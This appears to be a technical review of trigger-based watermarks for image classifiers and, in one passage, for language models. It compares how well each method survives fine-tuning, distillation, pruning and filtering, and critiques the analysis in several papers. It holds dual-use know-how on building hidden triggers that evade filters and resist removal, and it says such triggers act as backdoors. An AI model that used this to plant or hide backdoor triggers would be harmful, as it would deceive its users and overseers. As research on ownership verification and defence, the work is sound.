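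They argue that, to first order, the copyist's autoencoder affects the loss only through its gradient at the carrier images. All the autoencoders approximate the identity function on such images, so their gradients are similar, and averaging several gives a good estimate of the copyist's. This explanation must be incomplete. If the gradients were close to the identity, any small stamp would pass, yet the ordinary stamp lost nearly all its labels. Li and Wang also report an error of less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ between shadow gradients, so two shadows should do about as well as eight. Probably a visible stamp is too large a change for the first-order estimate, and using more shadows helps because the autoencoders differ more away from normal images.

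All the autoencoders in this test also had the same fully connected architecture. The convolutional autoencoder that Namba and Sakuma used on MNIST left 99 per cent of "TEST" triggers intact, so filters differ widely even on this simple dataset. Li and Wang don't report how accurate their classifier was on normal images that had passed through the filter. If the filter lowers that accuracy a lot, a copyist won't use it, and the owner has less need for special stamps.

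Their estimate of the chance of a false match is far too low. They put the chance of matching 94 per cent of 60 triggers below 5 in a sextillion (10²¹) by treating each trigger as a separate guess, but all 30 triggers with the same stamp have the same label. If an unmarked network puts all images with the same stamp in one class, and that class is random for each stamp, it has about a 1 in 100 chance of matching all 60 labels. The owner would need more stamps with different labels and, as with post-triggers, a check against unmarked networks.

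The stamps are built to survive reconstruction by an autoencoder and need not look natural. In the three-number example, the stamp uses a direction that the autoencoder keeps but no normal picture uses. On the real datasets, the finished stamps are patterns that a person would notice on a digit or a shirt. They could therefore pass an autoencoder and still be caught by a detector trained on examples, such as the one Hitaj and Mancini built. A copyist who knows the method can train such a detector on stamps made with other keys.

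Li and Wang didn't fine-tune the marked networks in this paper, and they didn't test the later post-triggers against an autoencoder filter. An owner could add the filter term to the post-trigger loss and optimise the triggers to withstand both attacks. But that owner has no training photographs, so the shadow autoencoders would have to train on stand-in images and might poorly approximate an autoencoder trained on real photographs.

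### The same problem in text

Owners of language models face a similar trade-off when they train a model to give a secret reply to a chosen prompt. A copyist can filter out prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a low probability. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average perplexity of 1,302 for prompts made of random word fragments, against 89 for ordinary instructions. Natural English phrases averaged 153, but customers can set off the secret reply by accident. The paper instead proposes sentences that mix several less common languages, which averaged 96. A language-identification filter flagged 37 per cent of these sentences on their own, but only 4 per cent when they were part of a question written mostly in one language, compared with 3 per cent of genuine questions. The mixed sentences should also survive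 fine-tuning better than English ones, because one pass of fine-tuning on mostly English instructions produced gradients about 24 times smaller for their words. The random fragments had even smaller gradients, so the prompts best protected from fine-tuning were again the easiest to filter out.

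## What lasting, inconspicuous triggers cost

Making trigger labels last usually lowers a network's accuracy on normal pictures. In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared watermarks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and a 2026 revision adds newer methods. They marked 20 networks with each method and attacked them using a fifth of the training data. A copy counts as recognised if it matches more triggers than 19 of 20 unmarked networks do. This rule wrongly flags about one unmarked network in 20, so the percentages below overstate how well every method works.

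| Watermark | Accuracy (%) | Recognised after fine-tuning (%) | After distillation (%) | After pruning and fine-tuning (%) | After pruning sensitive neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a logo | 94.2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Unrelated pictures | 94.1 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 95 |
| Entangled watermarking | 91.5 | 60 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Xiao and colleagues' invented class | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 90 |
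| MEA-Defender | 76.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Unmarked networks had an accuracy of 94.6 per cent. Using unrelated pictures as triggers lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the owner could recognise just four of the 20 fine-tuned copies. Entangled watermarking lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and let the owner recognise 12 copies. MEA-Defender lowered it by 17.7 points and let the owner recognise all 20.

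The results for the other attacks are less consistent. Every copy marked with unrelated pictures was identified after pruning and fine-tuning, but most were not identified after fine-tuning alone, so the two attacks probably used different strengths of fine-tuning. The watermark of Xiao and colleagues is also an exception, because it lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points and identified every fine-tuned copy. Its invented class probably helps, since no normal picture belongs to that class. It did worse under pruning, and on Caltech101 it identified none of the copies after pruning and fine-tuning.

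Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, developed entangled watermarking after looking at which neurons a small digit classifier used. Stamped triggers activated different neurons from normal digits, so a copyist could reproduce the normal behaviour without the watermark. They therefore add a training term that mixes the activations of the triggers with those of normal images from the secret class. For each image *i* in this combined set, the soft nearest neighbour loss is

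$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{group of } i,\ j \ne i} e^{-d_{ij}^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/T}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the activations of images *i* and *j*, and *T* sets how quickly an image's influence falls with distance. The loss is small if triggers and normal images form separate clusters, and large if they overlap. The owner trains the network to increase it while still classifying everything correctly.

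In their tests, extracted copies gave the secret label on an average of 38.39 per cent more of the triggers than unmarked networks did, compared with 5.77 per cent for plain marking. Accuracy fell by 0.81 points on average. They also trained many networks with different settings, and on Fashion-MNIST the more accurate ones tended to have weaker watermarks. Hu and colleagues measured larger losses of accuracy, which grew with the number of classes: 3.1 points on CIFAR-10, 6.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.2 on Caltech101.

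*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes each trigger from two normal photographs, for example by pasting part of a car into a picture of an aeroplane, and labels it "bird". One training term pulls the network's output for the trigger towards its outputs for cars and aeroplanes, while another trains it to answer "bird". These terms conflict, so an algorithm keeps rebalancing their weights. The first term helps the watermark survive extraction, as extracted copies kept 76.20 per cent of the trigger labels with it and 26.95 per cent without it.

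Their own marked ResNet-18 reached 83.57 per cent on CIFAR-10, better than the 76.9 per cent that Hu and colleagues measured but still 11 points below the unmarked network in Hu and colleagues' study. The training recipes differ, so the watermark may not account for the whole gap. It probably still lowers accuracy substantially, since Zhu and colleagues found a loss of about 10 points on Imagenette.

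### How much one label can carry

Hu and colleagues explain these results with two propositions. First, they prove that if the triggers are unlike any normal picture, some network does the normal task as well as possible while holding no information about the triggers' secret labels. Such a network can treat normal pictures exactly as before and give the same output for every trigger. In the two-weight example, this is the classifier after a copyist sets its second weight to zero.

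The proposition doesn't show that a copyist who lacks the triggers will find this network, and the pruned copies in the table suggest that copyists often don't. Taken literally, the proposition also applies to triggers that look normal. A few hundred particular photographs are a negligible share of all possible pictures, so a network could in principle give them all the same label and lose almost no accuracy. Real networks can't easily do this because they tend to treat similar pictures alike.

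The second proposition uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $\hat{Y}$ is the label that the network returns, *Y* the true class, $Y_w$ the secret label and *C* the number of classes, then

$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y) \le \log_2 C - I(\hat{Y}; Y)$$

With ten equally common classes, a label can carry at most 3.32 bits. A network that is always right uses all of them for the true class, leaving none for the watermark. If the network spreads its errors evenly, 0.47 bits remain at 94.6 per cent accuracy and 1.5 bits at 76.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues call this a capacity crisis, because a stronger watermark leaves fewer bits for accurate classification.

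The inequality is correct, but it describes a conflict between secret and correct labels on the same pictures. An owner needs the secret labels only on a few triggers and doesn't care whether the network classifies those triggers correctly. Any loss of accuracy on other pictures must come from how the network generalises from the triggers.

Their experiment fits this explanation. They used 250 rotated training images from one class of CIFAR-10 as triggers, giving them either one shared wrong label or a random label each. They then attacked the marked networks with 60 passes of fine-tuning or distillation. An unmarked network was 93.83 per cent accurate and matched 9.20 per cent of the trigger labels.

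| Secret labels | Accuracy (%) | Labels learned (%) | Left after fine-tuning (%) | Left after distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong class for all triggers | 82.52 | 95.47 | 10.13 | 46.53 |
| A random class for each trigger | 91.55 | 92.27 | 16.13 | 13.07 |

The shared label lowered accuracy the most, by 11.31 points. One class makes up 10 per cent of the test images, so the network had probably learned to misclassify nearly the whole class. The inequality can't explain this loss, because a secret label that is the same for every trigger carries no information in this sense.

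Random labels lowered accuracy by only 2.28 points, but most were lost in fine-tuning. Afterwards, about 40 of the 250 triggers still matched their labels, compared with 25 expected by chance. An unrelated network would do as well about twice in 1,000 tests, far more often than the limit of 1 in 10,000. The triggers were rotated training photographs. Their normal appearance did not make the labels last and probably made them less durable, as it did for the unaltered photographs that Namba and Sakuma used.

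### Reading the other probabilities

Hu and colleagues propose to put the watermark in the probabilities that a service returns for the less likely classes. Their method, TOPMark, has four steps:

1. The owner alters some training images, for example by rotating them, and gives each one a secret bit, 0 or 1.
2. A hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key splits the classes into two groups.
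3. For each trigger, the owner ignores the leading classes and averages the remaining probabilities in each group. The group with the higher average gives the bit.
4. During training, an extra loss pushes these averages towards the right bit.

Suppose a network gives an image of a rotated cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog, 0.03 for deer and 0.01 for lorry. If only cat is left out, and the hash puts dog and lorry in group 0 and deer in group 1, the group averages are 0.035 and 0.03. Group 0 has the higher average, so the bit is 0. The network still correctly classifies the image as a cat, so the watermark doesn't conflict with the normal task.

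The watermark lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on six datasets of images, text and tables. On CIFAR-10, the owner recognised every copy after each of the four attacks in the first table. Across the three image datasets, the average recognition rate was 99.5 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for the best competing method, which needs access to the network's weights.

These results assume that the service returns the probabilities of all classes. In separate tests on CIFAR-100 and a text dataset, the top three probabilities worked nearly as well. Hu and colleagues point out that many commercial services already publish probabilities, but the copyist controls the service's output and can return only the label if they suspect this kind of watermark. Rounding the probabilities would also help the copyist, since an accurate network often gives very little probability to any class but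 the leading one.

They did test adding random noise to the class scores. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the groups contain $n_0$ and $n_1$ classes, the difference between the group averages has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}$. With ten classes and the top three left out, that is about 0.76σ. With 100 classes it is 0.20σ, so the method withstands noise much better when there are many classes.

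A bit is also weaker evidence than a label. An unrelated network matches about half the bits by chance, so an owner with 50 triggers needs 39 matches to keep the probability of a coincidence below 1 in 10,000, compared with 15 when there are ten possible labels. TOPMark can meet this higher threshold because it loses so few bits.

The hash prevents a claimant from tuning the decoding rule to an innocent network, but it doesn't restrict the choice of triggers. A dishonest claimant could still collect ordinary pictures and assign each one the bit the innocent network already gives it. The owner therefore has to register the pictures and bits in advance, as with any other trigger set.

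### Letting features carry the watermark

Another way round the inequality is to choose secret labels that depend on the picture. Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, argue that a label lasts if the network has a good reason to give it. Their example is a horse with the colouring of a dog. If the owner labels it "dog", the network can learn the label from the colour. A copyist's own pictures of dogs then teach the copied network the same association, even though the copyist never has the horse. Their method, MAT, has four steps:

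1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Select the 100 training pictures where the correct class has the smallest lead over the runner-up, or trails it.
3. Relabel each picture with that runner-up.
4. Train the network again, with an extra term that pulls each trigger's activations towards the average activations of its new class.

They extracted copies using pictures the owner had not trained on. The owner's network returned either its probabilities or only its labels. The last row gives estimated match rates for a network trained without the triggers. Li and colleagues tested ownership by comparing each copy's matches with that network's, and the estimates are the rates consistent with their published p-values.

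| Trigger labels matched (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on probabilities | 74 | 77 | 82 |
| Best rival watermark, same attack | 46 | 11 | 9 |
| Copy trained on labels only | 56 | 9 | 6 |
| Network that never saw the triggers (estimate) | 25–30 | 15–20 | 45–50 |

The copies trained only on labels for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had accuracies of 15 and 6 per cent, too low to be useful, so losing the watermark in them matters little.

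The choice of label mattered as much as the choice of picture. On CIFAR-10, copies kept 32 per cent of the labels when Li and colleagues gave the same ambiguous pictures random labels, and 12 per cent when they gave random pictures runner-up labels. On CIFAR-100, random pictures with runner-up labels reached 56 per cent, so most of the effect there seems to come from the runner-up labels.

On CIFAR-10, the extra pull on the activations raised the share of surviving labels from 52 to 74 per cent but again lowered accuracy, from 91.70 to 87.90 per cent. Ambiguous pictures are also scarce. With 100 triggers, 75 labels survived, and with 200 only 88 did, so adding triggers doesn't strengthen the owner's evidence much.

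### False matches

The last row of the table shows the drawback of choosing labels that fit the pictures. On ImageNet, random guessing would match one label in a thousand, but a network not trained on the triggers appears to match nearly half. The selection method makes this likely, because pictures that are ambiguous to one network, or that it misclassifies, tend to have the same effect on other networks.

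An owner who assumes the usual chance rate of 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 needs 24 matches out of 100 to show copying. At a chance rate of 28 per cent, the owner needs 46. One copy, which came from a network marked without the extra pull and learned only from labels, matched 37 triggers. That looks like overwhelming evidence of copying at 10 per cent but falls short at 28 per cent, which fits the p-value of about 0.1 that Li and colleagues report for it.

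Labels based on features can still be better evidence overall. On CIFAR-10, the copy that learned from probabilities matched 74 triggers, compared with about 28 for an independent network. With random labels, the copy matched 32, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The first result is far less likely to be an accident. But the owner has to measure how often independent networks match rather than assume a rate of 1/*C*. One comparison network is not enough, because networks with similar training data can agree much more often. The independent models that Pautov and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 matched more than half of the fingerprint labels.

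A badly chosen trigger can lead to a false ownership claim. In Jia and colleagues' example, if the owner stamps a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten "1" and labels it "7", other people's networks will probably read it as a 7 too. They avoid this by placing the stamp carefully and, optionally, changing the trigger's pixels to lower an unmarked network's confidence in the secret label. They alternate these changes with ones that make the trigger easier to entangle, but take more of the confidence-lowering steps. Li and Wang's post-trigger loss has no comparable safeguard.

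Triggers that seem good individually can also distinguish poorly between networks as a set. In *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually judge fingerprints by how well they survive changes to the network, and neglect how accurately a few queries can identify one network among many. They choose the triggers with the largest marginal mutual information, which are those that add the most to what the other triggers already reveal. If two triggers always get the same answers from every network, the second adds nothing, however long its label lasts.

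### The link between trigger and key

Another drawback of post-triggers is that a forger can exploit the distance ε that the arbiter allows between a trigger and the image its key produces.

In the two-weight example, the original trigger is at (−0.6, 0.8). One adjustment with λ₁ = 1 moves it by 0.40, and it then keeps its label until the first weight reaches about 7.7. With λ₁ = 0.15 it moves by 0.79, and no increase in the first weight can flip its label. Suppose a false claimant's key also produces (−0.6, 0.8), and the claimant accuses an innocent classifier with weights (2.5, 0). To make the classifier label the trigger "plus", the claimant has to move it just over 0.6 along the first axis. An arbiter who allows a movement of 0.40 rejects the forged image, but one who allows 0.79, as the owner's more durable trigger requires, accepts it.

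The same comparison for images suggests that the tolerance matters in practice. Liu and colleagues made false claims using adversarial examples that changed each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, a distance of at most 3.5 for a 32 × 32 colour picture. By the earlier bound, post-triggers can move up to 1.5 with λ₁ = 1 and up to 3.9 with λ₁ = 0.15, so the looser setting could leave room for changes as large as those in the successful forgeries. The tighter setting may not be safe either, because attacks on undefended networks often need much smaller changes. However, a noise image may be harder to push towards a chosen label than a photograph, and nobody has tried this attack on post-triggers.

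Li and Wang analyse a different risk, which is that two honest keys produce triggers the arbiter can't tell apart. They estimate the probability that two independent codes conflict as

$$\frac{S(\epsilon)}{|\mathcal{U}|} \times \frac{C-1}{C}$$

where $S(\epsilon)$ is the largest number of codes whose post-triggers can lie within ε of a given trigger, and $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of all codes. The second factor is there because a collision does harm only if the two labels differ. Codes are long and the triggers in their tests were far apart, so this probability should be tiny. But the formula covers accidents, while a forger searches for a suitable image on purpose.

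### Near misses that set off the watermark

A marked network usually gives the secret label to other pictures that resemble the trigger. MEA-Defender includes a training term to prevent this. Lv and colleagues tested it on mixtures of cars and aeroplanes combined differently from the real triggers. A network marked without the term labelled 51.68 per cent of these mixtures "bird", the secret label. With the term, which trains the network on such mixtures with correct labels, the share fell to 5.32 per cent. The real triggers still worked every time, and accuracy didn't fall.

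*SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies these near misses more generally because they help a copyist who has the stolen network. The copyist doesn't need the owner's exact trigger to remove the watermark, since a substitute that produces the same label may be enough. The paper measures the problem by adding random noise to the trigger pattern until the secret label ties with the runner-up, and recording the standard deviation of the noise. A large value means that many similar patterns share the label.

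Their remedy is to train the network on both the real triggers with secret labels and noisy versions of the trigger with correct labels. During training, they repeatedly estimate how much noise normal pictures can take before the network's prediction changes, and add about that much to the trigger to make the noisy versions. The real triggers then end up about as tolerant of noise as normal pictures. The table gives results for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 and three removal attacks that rebuild a substitute trigger from the network.

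| Watermark | Noise the trigger tolerates | Labels left after Dehydra (%) | After MOTH (%) | After FeatureRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with "TEST" | 0.351 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Entangled watermarking | 0.386 | 5 | 21 | 95 |
| Abstract pictures | 0.066 | 15 | 76 | 97 |
| A different faint pattern for each image | 0.037 | 4 | 79 | 86 |
| Random 6 × 6 patch | 0.357 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| The same patch with SEW | 0.036 | 99 | 98 | 98 |

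The last two rows differ only in the extra training, and comparing them strongly supports using it. Accuracy fell by just 0.24 points, from 93.03 to 92.79 per cent. Fine-tuning and pruning removed the watermark only at settings that also ruined the classifier.

A low tolerance for noise doesn't by itself make a watermark hard to remove. The faint patterns tolerated as little noise as the SEW patch, yet one attack removed 96 per cent of their labels. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other features of a watermark also affect its resistance. Training on near misses may do more than shrink the region around the trigger. For instance, it may make that region harder for an optimiser to reach.

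Making a trigger more precise also makes it more fragile. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the inputs of the SEW network, recall of the watermark fell from 100 to 15 per cent. Accuracy on normal pictures also fell, from 92.97 to 62.56 per cent, so this attack would hardly be practical for a copyist. A trigger still needs to tolerate some change to pass through a cleaning filter, and a post-trigger also needs a large enough margin to survive fine-tuning. A larger margin normally causes more inputs that resemble the trigger to receive its label, unless the owner trains against them as SEW does.

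The copyist's ignorance of the trigger is also central to Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*. They treat watermarking as a game in which the owner moves first and keeps the trigger secret, and the copyist then decides how many neurons to prune. Their bound on the share of trigger labels that survives is

$$W \le W_0\, e^{-ak} + \epsilon_{\text{res}}, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma\,\eta}{\rho}$$

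Here $W_0$ is the share before pruning, *k* the fraction of neurons removed, ρ the fraction of neurons that carry the watermark, γ the proportion of triggers in the training data, and η how effectively the copyist finds the watermark neurons. The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{res}}$, is the share that remains because the copyist can't reconstruct the trigger exactly. The best amount of pruning for the copyist is the point where the lost accuracy and extra effort from removing one more neuron equal the gain from weakening the watermark.

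In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, pruning 5 per cent of the neurons lowered recall from 90.39 to 85.04 per cent and accuracy from 79.47 to 78.85 per cent. The fitted decay rate, *a*, was about 1.25. If the exponential curve continued that far, getting recall down to 30 per cent would mean removing about 88 per cent of the neurons. In the most sensitive layer examined, *a* was 7.28, and removing 15 per cent would be enough. A copyist who knows where to prune therefore needs to prune far less, which supports the idea that the owner's secret is valuable.

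The rest of the analysis is less convincing. Huang and colleagues conclude that watermarks concentrated in fewer neurons are more robust, but their own formula implies the opposite, because a smaller ρ makes the exponential fall faster. They also assume that concentrating the watermark makes it easier to prune away. The experiments don't resolve the contradiction because they all use the same small stamp in 1 per cent of the training images. The watermark also kept 85 per cent of its labels, so it was barely under attack.

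A trigger that survives further training helps the owner, but it is also a backdoor. Anyone who learns it can make the network and its copies return a wrong answer.
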